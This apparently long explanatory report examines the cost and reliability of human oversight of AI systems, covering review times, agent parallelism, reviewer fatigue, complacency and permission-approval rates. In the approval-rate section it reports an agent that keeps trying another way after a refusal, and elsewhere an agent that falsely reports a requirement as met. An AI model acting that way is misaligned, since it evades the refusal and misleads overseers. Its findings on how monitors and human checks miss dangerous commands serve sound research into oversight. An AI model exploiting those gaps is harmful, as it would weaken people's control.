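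Companies also report disengagements, when the self-driving system hands over control or a human takes it, but these counts are a poor substitute. Waymo reported 21 disengagements in 2020 over more than 600,000 miles, or about one every 29,000 miles. But Senator Markey's office cites a Reuters interview with a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly had to disengage the system and intervene about 30 times a day, more than Waymo reported for all of 2020. Nobody has publicly explained the difference. The official count may have left out remote help of the kind the operator described.

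Comparing disengagements between companies is harder still, because their remote staff do different things. Tesla's staff can drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort, while Waymo's can only prompt it to move at 2 miles per hour. So staff might take over a blocked car at one company but only advise it at the other. A company that drives mostly on easy roads will also have fewer disengagements per mile, even if its software is no better. Paid assistance hours per mile would be easier to compare, provided companies also reported collisions and stranded vehicles.

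### Running software agents in parallel

The fan-out formula also applies to software agents. If an agent works for 20 minutes and its user then needs 10 minutes to read the result and reply, the user can run three at once. The agents described in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews typically finished within about a minute. If checking the result takes five minutes, the fan-out is only 1.2, and a second agent would spend most of its time waiting.

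By this formula, an agent that does the same task faster has a lower fan-out, because it returns sooner for review. When Olsen and Wood made their bouncing robots five times as fast, fan-out fell by almost two-thirds, but the robots together covered about 80% more ground per minute. Fan-out is therefore a poor measure of how much work a person gets done with agents.

Requests for approval shorten neglect time because the agent stops until someone answers. Users can avoid this by letting it run without manual approval. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users do this about twice as often as new ones, but also interrupt more. These habits show how long people leave agents alone, which may be longer or shorter than the agents can work acceptably on their own. Users waste time on unnecessary checks if they trust an agent too little and miss more errors if they trust it too much.

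A supervisor's loss of awareness may be a bigger problem with agents than with robots, because an agent that has misunderstood its task can go on producing plausible work, whereas a stuck robot stops moving. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents generate plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than people can meaningfully review them. Users also have to judge each permission request as it comes up while trying to get their own work done. The paper draws on earlier research and does not measure how performance changes with the number of agents.

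### Where to place a limited number of checks

Someone who supervises several agents can't follow each one closely, but can check its work a few times along the way. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, analyse when to do so. An agent works through a fixed number of stages, such as the sections of a report, and a person can check the work after only some of them. The best schedule is the one with the lowest total loss:

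total loss = misalignment of the final work + sum of the checking costs

Misalignment is how far the result is from what the person wanted. Luo and Ding assume that it grows with every stage since the last check, because the agent's idea of what the person wants becomes increasingly outdated. A check corrects part of the existing error and gives the agent better guidance for what follows.

If checks took no time, the gaps between them should be nearly equal, because errors build up during a gap and one long gap does more harm than two medium ones. But a later check usually takes longer because there is more work to read. The best schedule therefore moves checks earlier, which saves reading time but allows some extra misalignment. Luo and Ding prove that, under their assumptions, the gaps before successive checks should never get shorter. If reading time rises steeply enough, all the checks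 should come right at the start.

An example of their simplest model has ten stages and three checks. The error in a new stage is 1 unit for each stage since the last check, counting the new one, and a later check removes half of it. If reading adds nothing to the loss, the best schedule is to check after stages 3, 6 and 9, which leaves 10 units of misalignment. Checking after stages 1, 3 and 7 leaves 13. But if each check means reading every stage so far, and each stage read adds 1 unit of loss, the evenly spaced checks add 3 + 6 + 9 = 18 units, for a total loss of 28. The earlier checks add only 11, for a total of 24.

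Luo and Ding also tested several schedules on ten web pages that an agent built in ten stages. Language models played the agent, the human reviewer and the judge that scored the pages from 1 to 10.

| Checks after stages | Stages read in total | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 10 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 14 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 24 | 6.58 |

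Checking after stages 1, 3 and 6 gave about the same quality as the nearly even schedule, and the reviewer read a third less. The schedule of 1, 4 and 9 also had lengthening gaps but did worse than the nearly even one. In a second test, the agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 scientific papers. Average quality was between 4.86 and 5.06 for all five schedules with checks, so they differed mainly in how much the reviewer had to read.

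The case for early checks depends on having to reread the whole work each time, as the developers in Dhanorkar's study felt they had to after every fix. If a reviewer can safely read only what is new, late checks no longer take more time for the same amount of new work, and nearly even gaps are best again. The model also assumes that a later check can at least partly repair any error, but someone has to check before an agent deletes a database or sends a payment, wherever that step falls in the schedule.

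## How long does it take to check an AI system's finished work?

Checking finished work can take about four minutes for a fact an agent found on the web, or almost two hours for a professional document. On 220 professional tasks from OpenAI, reviewing a deliverable took 27% as long as doing the task by hand. Someone who reviews everything at that pace can work at most about 3.6 times as fast with AI, however good the model is. Reviewers also miss many errors. In one small experiment, people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers, even though judging them was their only job.

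### When the model tries first

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models from the researchers' employer, OpenAI, and from other companies on work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. For 220 tasks, experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled deliverables from a model and a human professional and judged which was better.

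A professional took an average of 404 minutes to do one of these tasks, and an expert took 109 minutes to review a deliverable. The professionals reported their own times, which other experts checked, while software timed the reviewers. At median wages, doing the task costs $361 and reviewing the deliverable costs $86.

Patwardhan and colleagues then consider an expert who lets the model try first. The expert reviews the draft and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task by hand:

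expected time = model time + review time + (1 − acceptance rate) × time by hand

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per draft, 90 times as fast as a person, and 39% of its drafts were acceptable, meaning that they won the comparison. If an expert checks each draft (109 minutes) and redoes the task when the draft is unacceptable (404 minutes), the expected time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The expert is therefore only 1.12 times as fast as without AI.

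The expert can also keep asking for new drafts until one is acceptable. If 39% of drafts are acceptable, this takes an average of 2.6 drafts, and the expert has to review each one. The total is 113.5 / 0.39, or 291 minutes, and the gain is 1.39.

| Model | Acceptance rate | Speed of the model alone | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
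| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models and the only one that made the expert slower. One in eight of its drafts was acceptable, so finding a good one took eight reviews on average, and more than twice as long as doing the task by hand. Letting a model try first saves time only if its acceptance rate is higher than the time needed to produce and review a draft, divided by the time needed to do the task by hand. With GPT-5's drafting time, this threshold is 113.5/404, or 28%.

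### Current models

Acceptance rates have more than doubled since GPT-5, which scored 38.8% when ties with the human professional count as acceptable. On the same basis, GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, according to Towards AI's *TAI #183*, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5. The original calculation gave GPT-5 almost the same score, 39.0%, so the older and newer figures seem comparable.

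The table applies the formula to the newer scores. It assumes that every model takes 4.5 minutes per draft and that people take as long as they did in 2025.

| Model | Acceptance rate | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 1.6× | 2.4× |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 1.7× | 2.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 2.1× | 2.9× |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.3× | 3.0× |
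| A perfect model | 100% | 3.6× | 3.6× |

The latest models may well do better than these, but OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no GDPval score. Further gains in acceptance can't make much difference in any case, because GPT-5.5 already reaches 2.3 with one try and a model that never failed would reach 3.6.

Review also takes up a growing share of the remaining human time. With GPT-5, the expert spends 109 of 355 minutes on review and the rest redoing failed tasks. With GPT-5.5, review takes 109 of 170 minutes.

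### What the calculation assumes

The 109 minutes are grading time, which may differ from the time a real reviewer needs. Real review could be faster, because the graders read at least two deliverables and had to learn what the task was, which the person who assigned it would already know. It could also be slower, because the graders only had to say which deliverable was better, while someone who signs off on a financial report may want to check every figure. The gain from one try with GPT-5.5 rises from 2.3 to 3.4 if real review takes half as long, and falls to 1.4 if it takes twice as long.

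The formula also assumes that reviewers always make the right decision. But GDPval's graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so whether a draft passes depends partly on who reads it. The study did not measure how many errors would remain after review.

It is harsh to assume that every failed draft must be redone from scratch. When other experts re-examined the GPT-5 drafts that had lost, they most often judged them acceptable but weaker than the human's work. In 23% of ratings, they judged the model's draft better. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only those drafts, 18% of the total, need redoing, GPT-5's gain with one try almost doubles to 2.2.

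About 3% of the losing drafts, or roughly one in 55 of all GPT-5's drafts, were catastrophic. This category covers work that would do real harm, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The formula counts only the time to redo these drafts, not the consequences if a reviewer misses one.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a working paper by one independent researcher, gives a range for GPT-5's gain with one try because the time needed for repairs is uncertain. The gain is 1.12 if every failed draft needs a full redo and 3.56 if repairs take no time.

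Some of the other assumptions make the model look more useful than it is. For example, the formula multiplies the average failure rate by the average task length, even though models did worse on longer tasks. Suppose that half the tasks take 200 minutes by hand and GPT-5 succeeds at 45% of them, and the other half take 608 minutes and it succeeds at 33%. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but because failures are more common on the long tasks, the gain drops from 1.12 to 1.09.

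The estimate for repeated tries assumes that each new draft has the same chance of success, although a model that has failed at a task once is probably more likely to fail again. Patwardhan and colleagues think their estimate is, if anything, too low, because the expert would improve the instructions after each failure and review the next draft faster.

The time needed to write the instructions is missing too. GDPval's requests contained all the context, including where to find the data and how to format the result. When the researchers cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. An expert who has to write the full version loses some of the time the model saves.

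The formula counts all the time spent reviewing the AI's work, without subtracting the time it would take to review the expert's own work. If the expert's work also gets a 109-minute review, including after a redo, the unaided task takes 513 minutes in total, and the gain with one try is 1.2 for GPT-5 and 2.7 for GPT-5.5.

### Measured times in software development

METR's first trial measured the whole job, from starting a task to making the changes that a colleague asked for. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 developers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. METR found that AI increased their time by 19%, with a confidence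 interval of 2% to 39%.

The researchers also labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. When developers could use AI, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, developers spend about 11 of the 119 minutes on review and clean-up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent much of this time on code they did not keep.

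These developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were large, with high standards and many unwritten rules. METR thinks both facts contributed to the slowdown, and that the same tools could have saved time on a small new project or in unfamiliar code.

Lijo reproduced the 19% from METR's public data, but found that a different summary of the same tasks gives 24%. The 19% is the typical percentage change per task, and the 24% is the change in total hours, which would matter more to an employer who pays by the hour. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

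In August 2025, METR began repeating the trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The 10 developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

METR believes the true savings were probably larger, because the tasks developers held back were often those on which AI would have helped most. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI. Some developers said the quality of their code, tests or documentation differed with and without AI, so even the completed tasks may not be fully comparable.

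### Time saved and defects that escape

Lijo illustrates the problem with two analysts who use AI to write a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in 6. The second analyst saves 28 more minutes but lets two errors through. Skipping the check is worth it only if the errors take less than 14 minutes each, on average, to deal with later.

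Lijo therefore proposes reporting two numbers together:

time saved = 1 − (average time with AI / average time without AI)

excess escaped defects = share of outputs with a defect with AI − share with a defect without AI

An independent auditor counts the defects in the final outputs, including those made without AI, and doesn't know which are which. If AI saves time but lets more defects through, a third number shows when the trade is worthwhile:

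break-even cost of a defect = minutes saved per task / excess escaped defects

If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per 100 tasks, it is worth using as long as dealing with each extra defect later takes less than ten hours (18/0.03 = 600 minutes). The same ratio is standard in health economics, where it compares a treatment's extra cost with its extra benefit.

Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly.

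| Group | Correct answers | Minutes | Minutes saved | Extra wrong answers | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 | | | |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 | 6.8 | 13.9 points | 6.8 / 0.139 = 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 | 11.5 | 24.5 points | 11.5 / 0.245 = 47 minutes |

Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes, which is ten minutes longer than the task took without AI. A client who has acted on bad advice could lose far more than that. The group given an overview of prompting was both the fastest and the least accurate.

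The experiment shows what can happen when people use AI for the wrong task, and other studies found better results. Lijo collects several of them:

| Work | Time with AI | Quality with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A short programming task | 56% less | Success rate 7 points higher (not significant) |
| Professional writing | 40% less | Grades 18% higher |
| Consulting tasks that suited GPT-4 | 25% less | Scores 30–34% higher |
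| Physicians' cases | 119 seconds more per case | Reasoning scores 6.5% higher |

The physicians did better work but took longer. Their study reported a score but no error rate, so a break-even cost cannot be calculated for them.

The measure can also put a price on skipping review altogether. If an expert reviews every GPT-5 draft on GDPval and redoes only the bad and catastrophic ones, each task takes 185 minutes. Using the drafts unread takes 4.5 minutes but lets through the 18% that are unfit for use. The break-even cost is about 180/0.18, or 1,000 minutes. Skipping review would therefore save time overall if an unfit deliverable cost less than about 17 hours on average to put right. That may be true of an internal slide deck, but it is unlikely for work where one of the failures could be a wrong diagnosis. (This treats the review as perfect and ignores defects in the expert's own work.)

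How much a reviewer checks depends partly on how often they expect to find an error. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers, so the result may not apply to people. The reviewer could check up to nine figures in each financial brief, and 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error.

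### Does a better display help people find errors?

Users can check the steps an agent took as well as its answer, but the record of those steps is often long. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people use such records. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that browses the web and logs its actions with explanations and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

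In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One task was to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. Another participant believed an entry in the log that the agent had put three items in an online shopping cart, but the cart contained two.

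In the second study, people judged finished answers instead of supervising the agent live. The study compared three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The full log was also available.

| Summary | Average time per answer | Wrong answers that people recognised | Correct answers that people recognised |
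|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 391 seconds | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links | 390 seconds | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | 525 seconds | 65% | 100% |

The specification led to the best judgments but took about a third longer than the others. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Participants were also thinking aloud, which adds to the times. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This mistake is easy to make with a flowchart, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page.

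For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full log, with links from each requirement to the relevant step. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers in each set were wrong, and participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
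| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People did not catch more errors with the new display. The published averages imply that they found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small difference in accuracy comes from two correct answers that people rejected when using the ordinary log. People found errors 41 seconds faster with the new display, but they were more confident when they missed one. A confident reviewer is less likely to take a second look or ask a colleague.

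The study had only 12 participants, so the time saving could be due to chance, and the effect on confidence is barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers wrote the new display's notes by hand, following the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. A row of ticks may partly explain the misplaced confidence.

Participants could check facts in a browser, and many redid the task. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday use, so people could miss a larger share of errors at work.

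### Checking that falls on other people

An expert who forwards a GPT-5 draft without reading it spends 4.5 minutes, and the colleague who receives it needs about 109 minutes to review it. The sender appears to work 90 times as fast as someone working by hand, but if the colleague also has to redo the failures, the two of them together are only 1.12 times as fast. The same applies to a journal referee who receives an unchecked manuscript or a volunteer who maintains an open-source project, except that the sender may never know how long the review took. These reviewers may also need longer than GDPval's graders, who had the original request and the reference files.

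METR's first trial contains some direct evidence from open-source projects, where another developer typically reviewed each change. For 230 of the tasks, METR recorded how long authors spent on fixes after this review, and Lijo compared these times. They averaged 14.9 minutes when authors could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they could not. This suggests that reviewers sent back more work when AI was allowed, but the 5.2-minute difference is not statistically significant, with an interval from 0.6 minutes less to 12.1 minutes more. The figures also exclude the time reviewers spent reading.

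The reviewers probably had more to read when developers could use AI, because the developers then submitted 47% more lines of code per hour that they had expected a task to take. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on real software problems. Even agents that solved most of the problems wrote changes that were consistently longer than the reference solutions. A maintainer who reads every line spends more time on a longer change, even if it contains no errors.

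## How do fatigue and inattention change the cost?

An hour of oversight costs the same whether or not the person is alert, so each error caught costs more when they catch fewer. In a test by Anthropic, people refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which more than triples the cost of each refusal. But people don't always catch less in long sessions. Specialists in England who read up to 200 women's mammograms without a 20-minute break got faster, with no clear drop in the number of cancers they found.

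### The cost of each caught error

Fatigue enters the account through the detection rate:

cost per error caught = hourly cost / (errors present per hour × detection rate)

Suppose a reviewer costs $30 an hour and reads work that contains 10 errors an hour (all figures invented). If the share of errors they catch falls from 80% to 50%, the cost per caught error rises by 60%.

| Errors present per hour | Detection rate | Caught per hour | Escaped per hour | Cost per error caught |
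|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 | $3.75 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 | $6.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | $37.50 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | $60.00 |

Escaped errors usually cost more than the wage. If each one costs $20 to deal with later, an hour in the first row costs $30 + $40 = $70 in total, while an hour in the second row costs $30 + $100 = $130.

As in the Pong experiment, each error costs more to catch when errors are rarer. Paying $60 to catch an error is still worthwhile if the error would do $500 of damage.

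### Does detection fall during a long watch?

Psychologists call a fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s to find out how long airborne radar operators should work. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* describes the test, in which participants watched a pointer that moved one step around a blank dial each second. They reported when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes. Within half an hour they detected about 10% fewer skips, and performance stayed low for the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored it completely.

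*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. The broadest estimate it reports comes from a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which covered 42 studies and 138 experimental conditions. People's ability to tell targets from non-targets fell by an average of 0.71 standardised units between the start and end of a session. This effect is substantial, but it can't be converted directly into a percentage of missed errors.

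Researchers still dispute what causes the fall. People may become worse at telling targets from non-targets, or more reluctant to report a target when unsure. The cause affects the labour cost because a more reluctant reviewer also raises fewer false alarms, each of which takes someone's time. Klein and Feltmate warn that people in these experiments often raise so few false alarms that growing reluctance can look like a loss of ability.

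Evidence from real workplaces is scarcer and more reassuring. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 specialists who read mammograms from 1,069,566 women. The specialists worked at their own pace and chose when to take breaks.

| | Start of session | 200th woman |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading time | 73.7 seconds | 55.1 seconds |
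| Women recalled for more tests | 4.66% | 3.24% |

The researchers' conclusion that there was no vigilance decrement is slightly too strong. Their estimate is an odds ratio of 0.998 for every five additional women, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded over 200 women, that is a fall of about 8% in the odds of detecting a cancer, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. But reading time fell by 25%, so even at the pessimistic end of the interval the specialists spent slightly less time per cancer found. Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm from a missed cancer, which far outweighs 20 seconds of reading.

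Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of the decrement in real work:

| Work | Finding |
|---|---|
| Wartime radar | Detection fell after 30 to 45 minutes |
| Air traffic radar, with simulated signals | No decline among 16 operators |
| Airport baggage | Screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes detected as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 |
| Mammograms in Norway | Cancers found fell by 5% over 100 cases, and false alarms by 19% |

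The laboratory results probably apply best to people who have to watch a running system at the pace the system sets, such as someone supervising a robot. Someone reviewing finished documents can slow down or stop, as the mammogram readers could.

### Reliable systems and rare errors

People also check less when a system rarely fails. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines automation complacency as monitoring a system less often than one should and making mistakes as a result. It describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but their detection was still worse than when they did the task by hand. Both novices and experts are susceptible to complacency. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance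 of an error.

When errors are rare, each one takes more labour to find, so an employer may sensibly decide to check a smaller share of a reliable system's work. Reduced checking becomes complacency only when people check less than the remaining errors justify.

A person who does check can still miss errors because they are rare. Baddeley and Colquhoun found this low-prevalence effect in a 1969 experiment, which Klein and Feltmate describe. Every two seconds, participants saw a row of six discs and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The researchers varied how often a larger disc appeared, from 2% to 36% of the time. When larger discs were rarer, participants detected a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms.

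Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a model that explains this. In the model, when targets are rare, people stop searching each image sooner and need stronger evidence before they report anything, but their ability to recognise a target stays the same. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment behaved similarly when told to expect few errors.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind of drift among people who review AI work. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom reviewed at least ten code changes that agents had submitted to open-source projects. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on the code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews.

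Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than a justified increase in trust. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The changes did not get smaller either, and approval tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the date. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

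More approvals and fewer comments don't necessarily mean that reviewers became careless. The same changes would have occurred if the agents' code had improved, because reviewers would have found less to criticize. All four of the main agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they can't rule out this explanation.

### What does a 97% approval rate show?

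Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run a command. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one of the dangerous ones. You can't tell these two reviewers apart by approval rate alone.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide whether to approve an agent's requests, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Refusing can also create more work. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent kept trying another way.

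The rate also leaves out requests that people no longer see. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user approval to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

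To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Fatigue explains only part of this. Even early in a session, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so a fresh reviewer would have been a weak safeguard. People may well be more careful with their own files than the testers were in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. Anthropic was also promoting the automated check.

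A low detection rate can make even quick approvals expensive. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, each request takes five seconds to read, and a developer costs $60 an hour, reading 1,000 requests costs about $83. If the developer detects 13.6% of dangerous commands, each one caught costs about $610, not counting the cost of the interruptions.

### Checking without finding the error

People can put real effort into checking and still miss an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues gave each of 36 participants six short programming tasks. Two of the tasks contained a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the basic tests provided. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%.

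The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the basic tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. In 23 cases, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges, and rerunning an example without a refund would not have exposed the error.

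Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Dividing the total time on all 71 tasks by the 28 successes gives almost 20 minutes per defect caught. That figure includes the time spent getting the agent to write the code, and participants spent some of the extra time on successful tasks repairing the defect.

A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the code in the task just before had visibly failed. They fixed 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. The second group had only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

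The researchers also recorded eye movements, heart rate and breathing to try to detect poor oversight as it happened. None of these reliably distinguished people who caught a defect from people who missed it, but programming skill did make a difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, so a cheaper reviewer can cost more per error caught.

### Strain and harm that the hourly wage leaves out

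Oversight can also exhaust people. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and co-authors surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies for *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026). Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*.

Rogelberg (2026) writes in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* that workers whose use of AI required close oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Among people with "brain fry", 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of other AI users. Search Engine Journal reports that they also scored 11% higher on a measure of minor errors and 39% higher on a measure of major errors.

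These figures are people's ratings of their own mistakes, not measured error rates, so a score that is 39% higher doesn't necessarily mean 39% more errors. The survey also can't establish cause, since people in demanding jobs may both oversee more AI and feel more tired. The question attributed the fatigue to AI, so anyone who answered yes had to accept that explanation. The Decoder adds that BCG advises companies on adopting AI, which gives BCG a commercial interest in the subject.

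Smaller studies suggest why checking might be tiring. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help increased people's workload when they read code, regardless of the code's length or the reader's experience. The researchers attribute the increase to readers having to understand the code themselves and also compare the AI's account with their own. One developer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) was accountable for the results and so checked them line by line, and found the work harder with AI.

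Some oversight does more serious harm to the people who do it. Content moderators and some annotators spend their days looking at violence and sexual abuse so that companies can remove it or train models to recognise it. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement shows that hourly wages had not covered the full cost of the work, though it doesn't show how common such harm is.

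The account can include this harm in the hourly cost. If 1,000 hours of such work lead on average to $2,000 of treatment and $3,000 of lost earnings (again, invented figures), the true cost is $5 an hour higher, a 50% increase for someone paid $10 an hour. Workers often pay this cost themselves, so the price of a label does not include it. Rest breaks do not undo the harm, which can last for years after the job ends.

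### What do the remedies cost?

A paid ten-minute break after every 50 minutes of work makes each working hour cost 20% more. The break pays for itself if it raises detection by at least a fifth, for example from 50% to 60%. Mackworth's results suggest that breaks can achieve this on a monotonous watch. The evidence for self-paced review is much weaker, yet some rules require a break every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in baggage screening. Breaks also had a drawback for the mammogram readers, whose recall rate rose again after each one. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting such experts choose how long their sessions last.

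Rotation costs less than rest breaks because people can do other useful work between watches. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating code reviewers so that nobody handles too many of an agent's changes, and having someone recheck long runs of approvals, but they tested neither idea. If a newcomer needs 40 minutes for a review that takes a regular reviewer 30, the review costs a third more, and the newcomer would have to catch a third more errors to keep the cost per error caught the same.

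Planting known errors is probably the most cost-effective remedy. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 10 real errors, and a manager adds 40 outputs with known errors. Reading time rises by 4%, so detection of the real errors needs to rise only from 50% to 52% to keep the reading time per real error caught the same. Baddeley and Colquhoun's results suggest that reviewers would detect a larger share of errors if errors were more frequent, though they would also raise more false alarms. Airports routinely mix simulated threats into baggage images.

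Planted errors also let managers measure the detection rate, which they would otherwise have to guess. With 40 planted errors and a detection rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. Someone has to write the planted errors and make sure they never reach a customer.

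Telling reviewers how they did may also help. Mackworth found that feedback reduced or eliminated the decline in vigilance, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the increase, and one participant said that seeing the results had made them suspect a trap.

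A second reader doubles the labour. If two people each catch half of 10 errors and miss them independently, together they catch 7.5. If each spends an hour at $30, the first reader's 5 errors cost $6 each and the second reader's extra 2.5 cost $12 each. If each reader catches 80%, the second adds only 1.6 errors, at almost $19 each. The gain is smaller still if both tend to miss the same errors, as the annotators in OpenAI's summarisation project apparently did. English breast screening still has two specialists read every mammogram, which is easier to justify when a miss can be fatal.

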